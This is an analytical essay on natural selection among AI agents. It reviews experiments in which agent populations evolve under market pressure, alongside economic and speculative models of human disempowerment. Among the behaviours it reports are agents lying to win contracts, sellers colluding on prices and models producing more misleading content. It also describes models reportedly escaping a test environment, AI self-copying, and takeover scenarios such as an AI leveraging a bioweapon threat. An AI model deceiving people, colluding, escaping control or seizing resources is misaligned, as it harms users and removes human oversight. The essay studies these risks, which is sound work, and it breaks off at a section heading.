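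Competition should improve AI agents least in the kinds of work where their mistakes take longest to appear. Customers quickly find out if a translation is unreadable or a program crashes, but they may wait years to learn whether an agent gave good advice about a pension. Insurance, audits and published failure rates could give customers better information. Airlines have had similar measures for decades, and these may explain more of their safety record than competition does.

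### Agents that pay their own way

An agent would be in an ecosystem if it earned money, paid for its own computing and made copies of itself without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose it earns $50 a day, spends $40 on computing and needs $300 to start a copy. It can afford a copy every 30 days. Another version earns the same but spends $45 a day, so it can afford a copy only every 60 days. If each version starts with one agent and there is enough work for all of them, after 360 days there will be 4,096 agents of the cheaper version and 64 of the other.

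Nobody would have compared the two versions or chosen between them. The cheaper one might have better software, or it might have saved $5 a day by skipping security checks or leaving bills unpaid. Selection would favour it either way, at least until the shortcut cost more than it saved.

Humans would still have some influence over such agents, because customers would decide whether to pay them. The agents would be a little like house cats, which many biologists regard as only partly domesticated. People feed cats and prefer friendly ones, but most cats choose their own mates. Customers' preferences would matter less if the agents got more of their income from one another, or from theft.

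The table compares this case with others that people have discussed.

| Case | Who or what determines which systems spread | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers testing and releasing models | Developers | Normal practice |
| Companies hiring AI agents | Customers, mainly from price and visible results | Normal practice |
| People adapting open-weight models | Many separate users, including criminals | Common |
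| Programs that rewrite themselves to score better on tests | The people who write the tests | Research |
| Tierra and similar digital worlds | Competition, with no one choosing | Closed experiments |
| Computer viruses | Their authors' skill and the defences they meet | Common, but most don't evolve |
| Agents that fund and copy themselves | Competition, with no one choosing | No established case |

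The fourth row includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that Müller and colleagues describe as edging closer to an ecosystem. It picks an AI coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a changed version and tests the result. The agents can become better at improving themselves. Boudry points out that this is still breeding, although very fast, because people wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

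For the last row, neither side of the exchange had named an agent in the wild that supported itself and left a line of descendants. In October, Pilgrim and colleagues still described the case for harmful AI evolution as largely abstract. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have copied themselves in tests, in some cases without being explicitly told to, but acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability.

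Readers of Boudry's second essay objected that events had made it outdated. They cited an incident in which OpenAI models reportedly broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader called this functional self-preservation. Such an escape is a serious failure of control, but selection would begin only if the escaped system left lasting copies that differed from one another and spread at different rates. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks some will probably get loose eventually, through an accident or a deliberate release.

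## Experiments with populations of competing AI agents

Researchers have studied selection among AI agents directly by building small markets in which agents compete, go bankrupt and leave copies. Behaviour in such a market can change through selection, learning or training. Suppose a company's sales agents become more dishonest over a year. The company may have kept copying the agents that sold the most, which happened to be the dishonest ones (selection). Each agent may have noticed that lying worked and lied more (learning). Or the developer may have retrained the underlying model on successful sales pitches (training). Only selection can change the typical agent without changing any individual agent. Several well-known experiments on "evolving" agents are about learning or training instead.

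### A market for arithmetic

The clearest test of selection is the artificial market of Pilgrim and colleagues. Its twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem to solve without a calculator, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

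One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token an agent wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). To replace a bankrupt agent, the experimenters had Claude rewrite the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, without telling Claude what the market paid for.

At first, the average agent lost about 215 units a round in the market with fines and 209 in the market with charges for text. At that rate, it would go bankrupt in the fifth round in either market.

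A third, neutral condition had no money. The experimenters removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
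| Charges for text | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The prompts from the last rounds explain the difference. They included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" where there were fines, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" where there were charges for text. No agent had worked out that silence was profitable, because none had any memory or knew how the market worked.

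Silence did not make the average agent profitable. By the last round, an average answer still cost 160 units and earned 100. To outcompete the others, an agent only had to lose money more slowly.

### Why accuracy fell when nobody penalised it

Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so a prompt that discourages long answers also causes mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens was 0.82. Biologists call such characteristics *correlated traits*. Selection on one also changes the other, because the same mechanism affects both.

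The share equation shows how large the side effect is. If every agent keeps its traits and passes them on exactly, the average value of any trait, z̄, changes at the rate

dz̄/dt = Cov(z, g)

The right side is the covariance between the trait and the growth rate. It is negative if agents with more of the trait tend to grow more slowly, even if the trait has no effect on growth. Suppose half the agents work silently and get 10% of answers right, while the other half write out their work and get 80% right. If the silent agents are cheaper and therefore grow faster by 20 percentage points a round, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (10 − 80) × 0.2, or −3.5. Average accuracy therefore starts falling by 3.5 percentage points a round.

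Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew about this link between writing and accuracy. Other links are much harder to foresee. Their paper cites a 2025 finding that training a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in ways unrelated to code. A company that selected its agents for one convenient trait could similarly end up with agents that have other traits it didn't expect.

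### What the neutral condition adds

Claude might tend to change prompts in a particular direction whenever it rewrites them, which could look like selection. The neutral condition tests for this by removing selection. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, apparently because rewriting made the prompts more elaborate. With only ten runs, the rise wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correcting for the number of tests), but it may well be real.

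If it is real, rewriting accounts for about half of the improvement in the market with fines. But selection against long answers had to overcome the tendency to elaborate, so its effect was larger than the drop from 37% to 10%.

Family trees give further evidence of selection. In eight of the ten runs with charges for text, all the agents in the last round descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition, where an average of 6.7 of the twenty founders still had descendants. About two agents were replaced each round in both conditions, so turnover alone can't explain the difference. In the runs with fines, about five founders still had descendants.

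An earlier experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), is harder to interpret because it had no neutral condition. Groups of twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives up some money and the recipient gets twice as much. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its money. The richest half survived each generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

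Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of five runs, while agents based on GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five. The result also depended on how a run began. In the three Claude runs where cooperation rose sharply, first-generation donations averaged between 50% and 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

Selection could have favoured generosity here, because agents saw how their partners had recently treated others and could reward the generous ones. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that the way Claude rewrites strategies caused some of the change. The agents had also been told that the best half would survive, so they could plan for selection.

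### An economy of specialists

Selection can also make a group of agents more useful. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built teams of agents that each did part of a job, such as planning or checking. The agents shared one language model but had different prompts. At each step, the agents whose prompts fitted the situation entered an auction. The highest bidder acted and paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it, and the agent that finished the task collected the reward. A good planner could therefore earn money without finishing the task, because the next agent could bid more to continue from a good plan.

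Agents paid rent, and those that ran out of money disappeared. Rich agents produced altered copies of themselves. A language model also wrote corrected versions of agents that had failed, so the system combined selection with learning from mistakes.

Each agent's bid stayed fixed from the moment it entered its first auction. Qi and colleagues prove that bankruptcy nevertheless pushes the bids that survive towards what acting is really worth:

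V\* − ε ≤ β ≤ V\*

V\* is the most that any suitable agent could expect to earn by acting in a given situation, including the payment from the next agent. β is the highest bid among agents that keep winning there and never go bankrupt, and ε is the maximum amount by which a newcomer may outbid the others.

Suppose acting is worth 10. An agent that bids 12 loses 2 on average each time it wins, and eventually goes bankrupt. An agent that bids 8 makes a profit until an equally good newcomer bids 8.5 and takes its place. The next newcomer might bid 9. If newcomers can outbid the leader by at most 0.5, the surviving bid settles between 9.5 and 10. No agent has to know what acting is worth, just as market prices can become accurate without any investor learning anything.

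The proof requires that the same situation keeps recurring, that payoffs don't drift, and that good newcomers always have some chance of appearing. Stable payoffs are a demanding condition, since each agent's income depends on the next agent's bid and the population keeps changing. The theorem also does not rule out collusion. Agents that overpay each other lose nothing as a group, so a cartel can survive if its outside income covers its costs. Qi and colleagues point out that the cartel is then the unit of selection.

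The economy greatly improved weak teams. On a set of mathematics problems, a team using a small Llama model went from 15.9% correct to an average of 43.9%, with a best run of 57.0%. A single agent using the same model without restrictions scored 51.9%, so the team didn't reliably beat it.

On questions about company finances, the full system averaged 52.5%. This fell to 33.5% when the researchers stopped making altered copies of rich agents, and to 26.0% when they stopped introducing corrected versions of failed ones. Correcting failed agents seems to have mattered at least as much as copying successful ones. In the same task, an agent with access to every tool multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while some types of specialist grew to between five and eight copies.

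### Agents that change their own behaviour

Selection and learning can favour different behaviour even when the rewards are the same. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine a line of identical agents that all choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, only agents that finish the task leave copies. In the other 20%, only agents that follow the rule do. An agent that learned from its own rewards would always finish the task, and would succeed 80% of the time. But if every copy did this, the line would die out in the first generation in which only rule-followers could leave copies.

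The line grows fastest if 80% of its members finish the task and 20% follow the rule, although each member then succeeds only 68% of the time. This split follows from the Kelly criterion for betting, applied to copies instead of money. If successful agents leave two copies each, the line grows about sevenfold in ten typical generations, compared with about fourfold for a line split 90 to 10.

Most experiments on deception have studied learning. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bid for contracts, and each agent's real abilities were known only to itself. After one session, an agent reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions. When its instructions contained nothing about deception, OpenAI's GPT-5 won 6% of contracts before this revision and 48% after it. The share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models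 changed in the same direction.

Ying and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their claim that deception emerged as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once everybody uses it. Every model had already lied in at least 84% of sessions before it revised anything. The experiment also couldn't test whether a strategy resists displacement, because it involved a single revision and no population.

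Agents could also win when the researchers steered the revision towards honesty. Google's Gemini won every contract this way, though such agents still said something false in about 40% of their turns. But deception carried over better to new situations. In nine unfamiliar settings, Alibaba's Qwen won all of its contracts after a revision that encouraged deception, but only 67% after one that encouraged honesty. However, the client never found out whether the winner could do the job, so lying couldn't damage an agent's reputation.

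Merely telling agents that they face elimination can change what they do. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had agents post memes to win votes on simulated social media. Ten models chose harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often, on average, when their survival depended on the votes. They did so from the first round, and no agents copied the winners, so the change was a reaction to the threat rather than an effect of selection. Selection might have worked against harmful posting, since returns fell for six of the ten models under the threat, and the more ethical agents finished higher overall when agents competed with each other.

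Learning can also undo earlier training. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), models trained to use tools appropriately did better than the untrained version at first. As they gained experience with simple problems, on which skipping the tool saved money, they got worse at complex ones and eventually did worse than the untrained version.

### Changes made from outside

Another model can also improve an agent's instructions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had two competing sellers set prices for 30 periods in each of four simulated markets. A language model then studied the results and rewrote the guidance that both sellers followed. After three rounds, each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn if a monopolist set both prices (p = 0.03). But their total profit hadn't changed significantly, and they had charged more than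 the competitive price even before the first rewrite.

The new guidance was to raise prices when the competitor did, while keeping a steady discount. Two sellers who follow it can push prices up without communicating. But the language model was optimizing for the sellers' combined profit, which rival firms wouldn't normally ask for, so the result is more relevant to a market where competitors buy their pricing agent from the same supplier.

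In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models themselves. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between the two versions in each pair, and the researchers trained the model on the more popular version. The table gives results for a method that also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

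| Model and task | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading content before | Misleading content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which refers to Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts became more popular and less misleading. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers. So the extra falsehoods weren't always what won people over. As in the arithmetic market, the side effect depended on which traits went together in each model.

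Like the simulated audience, real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Some of the false claims were ordinary. For example, one pitch said a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

The table below compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | What varies | What carries over | What decides | Process |
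|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts | Altered copies of prompts | Profit and bankruptcy | Selection |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies | Advice from survivors | Final wealth | Selection and learning |
| Qi and colleagues | Prompts and bids | Altered or corrected prompts | Auctions and bankruptcy | Selection and learning |
| Ying and colleagues | An agent's instructions over time | Its own rewritten instructions | The agent's review of a session | Learning |
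| Tian | Shared guidance over time | The rewritten guidance | A separate language model | Optimisation from outside |
| El and Zou | Versions of a message | Changes to the model | A simulated audience | Training |

### How strong selection might be in real markets

The arithmetic experiment shows that a market can select among agents that know nothing about it, with side effects that depend on which traits occur together. Because the experimenters set the strength of selection themselves, the experiment can't show how strong selection is elsewhere. It also used one model and a toy task, and the agents never traded or communicated.

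*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats selection pressure as how much a model's performance affects whether it is used for the next generation. In the arithmetic markets, only profit counted, and only five of the twenty agents could leave copies at any given time. But a real company may keep a mediocre agent because its staff are used to it or switching would be inconvenient.

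Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, found signs that users' habits matter. Ten simulated users chose among competing models for factual questions and gradually came to favour those that had given them correct answers. Qwen3, the most accurate model, received 58% of the questions in the second half of the simulation when it was available from the start, but only 36% when it arrived halfway through. DeepSeek V3.2, a weaker model, received about 12% in both cases. With only ten users, some of these differences could be due to chance.

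Whether accuracy is profitable also depends on the fine for mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a market with both fines and charges for text, but their averages allow a rough estimate. The accurate agents of the last round used 443 tokens and were wrong 6% of the time, while the silent ones used 160 and were wrong 90% of the time. Accuracy would be more profitable only if the fine for a mistake were above about 340 units, more than three times the payment for an answer. In a real market, the equivalent of the fine is mostly the business an agent loses when customers notice its mistakes, as with the careless bookkeeping agents.

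## Where unchecked selection leads

In the arithmetic market that charged for text, agents lost their accuracy because nobody paid for it. Several writers have worried that competition could eventually eliminate most of what people care about in the same way, including leisure, art, care for humans and perhaps consciousness. An agent that spends resources on music, rest or helping others has less to spend on growth, so it loses share to agents that spend nothing on these things. Others answer that an agent can grow as fast as its rivals now and spend the proceeds later, so competition need not change what agents ultimately want.

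### Other interests as a handicap

Suppose half of an economy belongs to agents that reinvest everything and grow by 30% a year. The other half belongs to agents that spend 1% of their income on music and grow by 29.7%. By the share equation, the second group shrinks to 1% of the economy in about 1,500 years. If its members spend 10% of their income on music, this takes about 150 years.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways unchecked selection could end badly. Both start with people becoming brain emulations, or *uploads*. In one scenario, uploads begin to rent abilities instead of using their own. They rent an arithmetic module to do their accounts, then a language module, and eventually an executive module that makes their personal decisions. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose out to their rivals. The result could be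 a rich and very intelligent economy in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except repetitive work.

Bostrom sees no strong reason to think either that evolution leads there by default or that it doesn't. He argues against the belief that evolution can be trusted to produce good results because it has done so until now.

Bostrom argues that people haven't evolved into joyless maximisers over thousands of years because human desires haven't caught up with modern conditions. Most men, for example, don't donate to sperm banks as often as they can, although this would give them far more descendants. Evolution could correct this in time. The Hutterites, a religious group opposed to birth control, have averaged nine children per woman. But human generations are long, while an upload could copy itself in days or less.

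Selection can also favour behaviour that looks useless. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to grow and carry it, and jokes and poetry may have been similar signs of fitness among our ancestors. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve jokes and poetry. Uploads don't need to attract mates, and an auditor who can inspect a program directly doesn't need an elaborate display. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own property.

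Outcompeted agents with other interests might run out of resources and die, or they might live on in comfort while their share of the total shrinks. Bostrom considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because the fast growers would take all the unclaimed resources that others could have put to better use. Not everyone will share this judgement about lost opportunities. A community with a thousandth of a very large economy could be much richer than all of humanity today.

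### Wages when workers can be copied

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) explained how cheap copying could produce a world of poor, hard-working minds through ordinary hiring and lending. His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who will make a copy of herself whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. A lender pays for the copy's hardware, and the copy repays the loan from its wages.

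Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, the hardware to run a copy of this lawyer costs $10,000 a year, and the copy would accept another $5,000 to live on. Copies are then worth making until the wage falls to $15,000. Most other contract lawyers would have to find different work, even though the total number of contract lawyers would rise. A few people with such modest demands would be enough to lower wages for the whole profession.

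Copying would also change which values are common. The people willing to work for the least pay would have the most copies, and lenders would speed this up by seeking out borrowers likely to repay. Hanson expected selection to favour whatever gave a line of copies the highest long-run financial return. Uploads too shy to copy themselves would become a smaller share of the population, and so would those who made unprofitable copies for companionship. Leisure would survive only as far as it made workers more productive. Attitudes to risk would move towards the Kelly rule, and uploads would come to see losing a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a party they had attended.

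A critique of Hanson's later book on the subject, at the economics site Econlib (2016), suggests that much of this could happen without evolution. If employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, they can start with humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life. That seems right, and it makes the scenario bleaker, because a single round of hiring would then have the same effect as many generations of selection.

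Hanson argued, however, that total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares, land or loans to uploads could get richer even as their own wages collapsed. Another Econlib article reports that he agreed the remaining humans might live far above subsistence, while much more numerous machines earned only their upkeep. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives his later estimate that an economy of uploads would double at least every month. People who had only a salary would have nothing, but $10,000 invested in such an economy would grow to about $41 million in a year.

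### AI agents that compete for land and energy

An AI agent that isn't based on a person also has a subsistence wage, which is the cost of its hardware and electricity. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, builds an economic model on this similarity. The model treats machines, conscious or not, the same way as people. Both absorb resources, supply work, and become more numerous if they absorb more than they need to maintain themselves. Economists normally distinguish the two, treating people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest.

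The model also includes something that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. In the simplest version, from Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), output is

Y = T^α (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α)

T is the amount of land, and α is the share of income that goes to landowners. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are how much work each human and each machine does.

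Suppose there are 100 units of land and α is one half. A person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output to live. A machine does the same work but needs only 0.1 units of output. The table shows what Korinek's equations imply if both populations grow until they can only just maintain themselves.

| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | Wage per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (no machines exist) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
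| People | 278 | 2,222 | 500 | 0.10 |
| People 21%, machines 79% | 100 | 8,000 | 900 | 0.06 |
| Machines | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

Once there are machines, no one can live on a wage, and people depend on the rent from their land. If they own all the land, its rent supports almost three times as many people as before. If they own 21%, the rent supports the same 100 people as before, but their share of output falls to 11%, so their loss is only relative. If they own less than 21%, the rent supports fewer people than before, and the loss is absolute. The last row also shows that an economy doesn't need human customers, since machines can produce for other machines.

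Korinek proves, in a more general version of the model, that if machines keep improving, human wages and numbers fall towards zero unless at least one of three things is true:

- AI agents have no property rights, so that people keep all the income from land and similar resources.
- AI agents have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into what humans consume.
- Some product that AI agents can't do without requires human labour.

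The second condition looks unlikely, because both people and data centres need energy. The third would fail after full automation. So the outcome in the model depends mostly on property. According to Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), AI agents could acquire property either legally, by being more productive or more patient than people, or through manipulation or force.

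The 2019 version compares people with horses, which lived alongside humans for centuries until tractors replaced them on farms. Unlike horses, people can own land, and those who do could live on the rent if machines replaced their labor, as long as the law protected their property.

Korinek also looks for signs that machines already compete with people for resources. He counts investment as the resources that machines absorb. By that measure, machines absorbed 18% of American GDP in 2018, while human consumption accounted for 68%. This is weak evidence, because investment includes houses and most factories make things for people.

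Scarcity may also take a long time to matter, because natural resources still earn only a small share of the world's income. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, the fall in wages similarly depends on something essential to production being scarce and hard to expand quickly.

People might legally own everything and still lose it to self-serving machines. In a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, some machines use resources to promote themselves instead of serving their owners. If people can't monitor the machines perfectly, the only stable outcome under competition reduces human consumption to catastrophic levels. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) welcomes the model but questions two of its assumptions. The first is that making more machines never gets more expensive, though it would if chips or energy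 ran short. The second is that people can defend themselves only by destroying machines that misbehave, though in practice they could also write better contracts.

### Institutions that no longer need people

AI could also push people aside without having goals of its own. In a scenario the AI researcher Andrew Critch described in 2021, companies replace their managers with AI because it is faster and cheaper, and those that automate most grow fastest. Soon mines, builders, chipmakers and power companies trade mainly with one another, too quickly for anyone to follow. Each company does well by its own measures, but together they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as clean water and farmland, until humans can't survive. Critch argued that replacing any one company or AI with a better-behaved one wouldn't help, because another would take over its role.

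In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to governments and culture as well as the economy. They argue that people keep these systems serving their interests deliberately, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, and also, less obviously, because the systems need people to work for them. A government that starves its population loses its soldiers and its tax revenue. If AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, the government loses little by neglecting its citizens.

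The systems also affect one another. Voters might try to protect people's incomes by law, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and persuasion. Each success gives them more money for the next attempt.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment, much as Korinek does in his model. In the relative case, people live well on dividends or welfare payments, but nearly all economic activity serves purposes they didn't choose and may not understand. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become too expensive for them.

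States that live on oil revenue provide a rough test of the claim about governments. Several do treat their citizens badly. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, doesn't. This suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' work, at least for half a century. But Norwegians still staff the police, the army and the ministries, so the example can't show what would happen if they didn't.

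Owners and voters would have AI advisers too. If those advisers were honest and capable, they would presumably warn people long before the water ran out. This is a good reason to doubt that people would fail to notice the danger, but a weaker reason to think they could stop it, because a shareholder who sees it can sell the shares but can't stop the other companies. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough.

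*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different assumption, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, riots or a change of government well before people become powerless. Whether this would stop the process depends on how much companies and armies still need people at that point.

### Colonists selected for speed

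On Earth, governments could at least try to restrain competition. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, considers a setting where that would be much harder. Probes travel to distant stars, build colonies and launch more probes. Whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights against travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The colonists' values vary, each colony makes its own decisions, and the process lasts a very long time.

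Suppose each hop is 10 light-years and probes travel at half the speed of light, so a hop takes 20 years. A colony that launches new probes after 30 years advances 10 light-years every 50 years, or at 20% of light speed on average. One that first spends 80 years building concert halls advances at 10%. After 10,000 years, the faster colonists are 2,000 light-years from home and the slower ones 1,000, with every star ahead of them already taken. Even if nobody preferred speed at the start, the only colonists left at the frontier are those who expanded as fast as they could sustain.

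Hanson shows that this competition is extremely wasteful. At the front, on average only one of the probes a colony launches survives to found another colony. If two survived, a rival could pull ahead by launching earlier and settling for one survivor. Colonists would also spend enormous resources on tougher probes. If one plain probe in a trillion survives the journey, halving the risk per light-year raises the survival rate to one in a million, so a tougher probe is worth up to a million plain ones.

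The model allows for untouched stars in the middle of large quiet regions, because the colonists are in too much of a hurry to exploit slow-growing resources. Hanson suggested that a wave of such colonists might already have passed our solar system. When Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the border, Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long but said that someone would have to model it. Hanson (2008) later made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate, since selection determines behaviour only where they don't.

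### Growing first and spending later

In 2012, Carl Shulman replied to this picture of colonisation. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The first can expand exactly as the second does until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can, and only then start creating happy lives.

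The only disadvantage of doing this is having to store the plan. A probe that can build a colony must already carry an enormous amount of information, and Shulman guessed that instructions to produce welfare later might add a billionth to it. Most of a probe's mass is fuel, machinery and shielding, so the extra data might slow its journey by only a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, these probes would be a hundredth of a light-year behind the pure expanders, which would matter less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

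These numbers are guesses, but the argument would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of a million. It does require that reachable space be limited. Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light-years can be reached, so the race ends before a tiny handicap can add up. Over an unlimited distance, even a handicap of a trillionth would eventually leave the slower civilisation with nothing. Near the end of the race, civilisations also have less and less reason to burn resources for speed, because few places remain to be won. Hanson accepted that this could work, but thought it would take great foresight and self-control.

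Paul Christiano made a more general argument in 2019, which he called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy too. Christiano applied the idea to long-term influence. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with quite different goals controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group could copy whatever the AI does. Each group can then expect as much influence as the AI gets, so people keep 99% of the influence on average.

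Copying is possible because most long-term plans begin the same way. Someone who wants to fill a galaxy with music and someone who wants to fill it with paperclips both need energy, knowledge and security first. If both pursue these equally well, their goals do not covary with their growth rates. By the equation for average traits in the arithmetic market, selection then leaves the mix of goals unchanged, just as the distribution of wealth stays constant among equally patient owners.

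Selection would still remove some values. A person who cares only about the next ten years has no reason to copy a strategy whose benefits arrive in a thousand. So the argument that art and kindness would survive holds only if somebody wants them to exist in the distant future.

Christiano called the idea an assumption because it can fail, and he listed many ways it might. The most important is that people may not know how to build capable AI that shares their goals, so they might be unable to copy what an unaligned AI does. Even if they can, their values may drift over generations. Many people may not care about the long term, or may hand their resources to an AI whose goals they misjudge. Humans are also physically fragile, and AI systems might be able to persuade them to give up what they own.

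Dai also argued that an AI that respects its owner's wishes may have to respect the owner's mistakes, and that people can't evaluate a strategy they don't understand. Christiano answered that the owner needn't choose the strategy. Instead of telling an AI to start a car company, the owner can tell it to make money and keep the owner in control of the proceeds. This helps with ordinary business decisions, but the AI must still be able to determine what counts as control when the owner can no longer follow what is going on.

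### What the disagreement depends on

The outcome depends heavily on whether agents can keep their values while everything else about them changes. Bostrom accepts that exact copying is easy for software, but points out that agents also change by learning, adding new abilities and combining modules from different minds. If one lineage in a thousand lost its original values in each generation, and none regained them, about 90% would still have them after 100 generations, but only about 0.005% would after 10,000.

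The number of generations therefore matters as much as the quality of copying. Hanson's colonists make short hops and go through many generations. *Space races* notes that probes that can travel very long distances would need only a few, which gives selection far fewer chances to act. An economy of AI agents might be closer to Hanson's case, since developers already replace their models within months. The agents' values are safe only if someone checks each new version against the original and the checks work.

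Bostrom adds that even people who want a value to survive may not pay to preserve it. If a million people each want there to be music in a million years, each can see that their contribution makes almost no difference, and all may spend their money on something else.

The opposing argument also works only if agents can put off spending on what they value. They can delay spending on future concerts, but not on food that people need this year. How far this sets an agent back depends on whether the spending grows with its wealth. Suppose an owner has $1 trillion, earns 30% a year and spends $10 billion a year on looking after a fixed number of people. A rival with the same wealth and return spends nothing. The owner's fortune at first grows one percentage point a year more slowly than the rival's, but this difference in growth rates shrinks as the fortune grows. In the long run, the owner's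 wealth settles at about 3% below the rival's.

Selection removes the owner entirely only if spending keeps up with income, as in the music lovers example. So keeping today's population alive and comfortable looks affordable in a fast-growing economy, provided the owners want to do it and land and energy don't become too expensive. Giving people a constant share of a growing economy would be a much greater competitive disadvantage.

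Putting off enjoyment until after the growth phase also works only if that phase ends. Shulman's civilisation can stop competing once there is nothing left to claim, but the right time to stop may never come in an economy that can always grow further, or where a rival could seize what others have saved. And if growth relies on workers who suffer, enjoying the results later doesn't make up for their suffering.

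A goal that a computer can measure, such as the number of copies of a program, is easier to hand over to an AI than a good life for everyone, so it may be easier to pursue. Bostrom's outsourcers raise a similar problem. If consciousness makes a mind less efficient, a lineage that stays conscious can't copy its rivals' best strategy. It could let unconscious machines do the work and keep the proceeds for conscious beings, but this works only if the machines hand the proceeds over and someone conscious is still there to receive them.

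Conflict is probably the hardest case for the optimists. Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's resources can release a disease that kills people and leaves machines unharmed. People could copy all of its investments and still have no equivalent threat. The AI might extract far more than its 1% without ever releasing the disease.

Conflict also changes what selection favours. An owner who earns a 30% return but then loses 40% of the total to raids ends the year with 22% less wealth. One who spends half of the return on a perfect defence ends it with 15% more. Well-defended agents could in principle have any values, but humans need air, food and water, and are much harder to protect than programs with backups in several places.

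Bostrom thinks a war might involve shifting alliances between agents with interests beyond growth and agents without them, rather than people on one side and machines on the other. If advanced agents could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, rival coalitions might bid for the support of anyone still uncommitted. Some slower-growing agents could then end up on the winning side, with a guarantee their allies couldn't break.

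## What could stop or steer selection

A holder's share of the economy, w, changes at the rate w(g − ḡ), where g is the holder's growth rate and ḡ is the average. A government can therefore slow or redirect selection by changing either w or the gap in growth rates. Taxes and spending rules change the gap. Break-ups, public funds and gifts of shares change w, which a holder starts with and passes on. A type of AI agent grows when somebody copies it, so rules about copying set its growth rate directly.

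### Taxing the gap in growth

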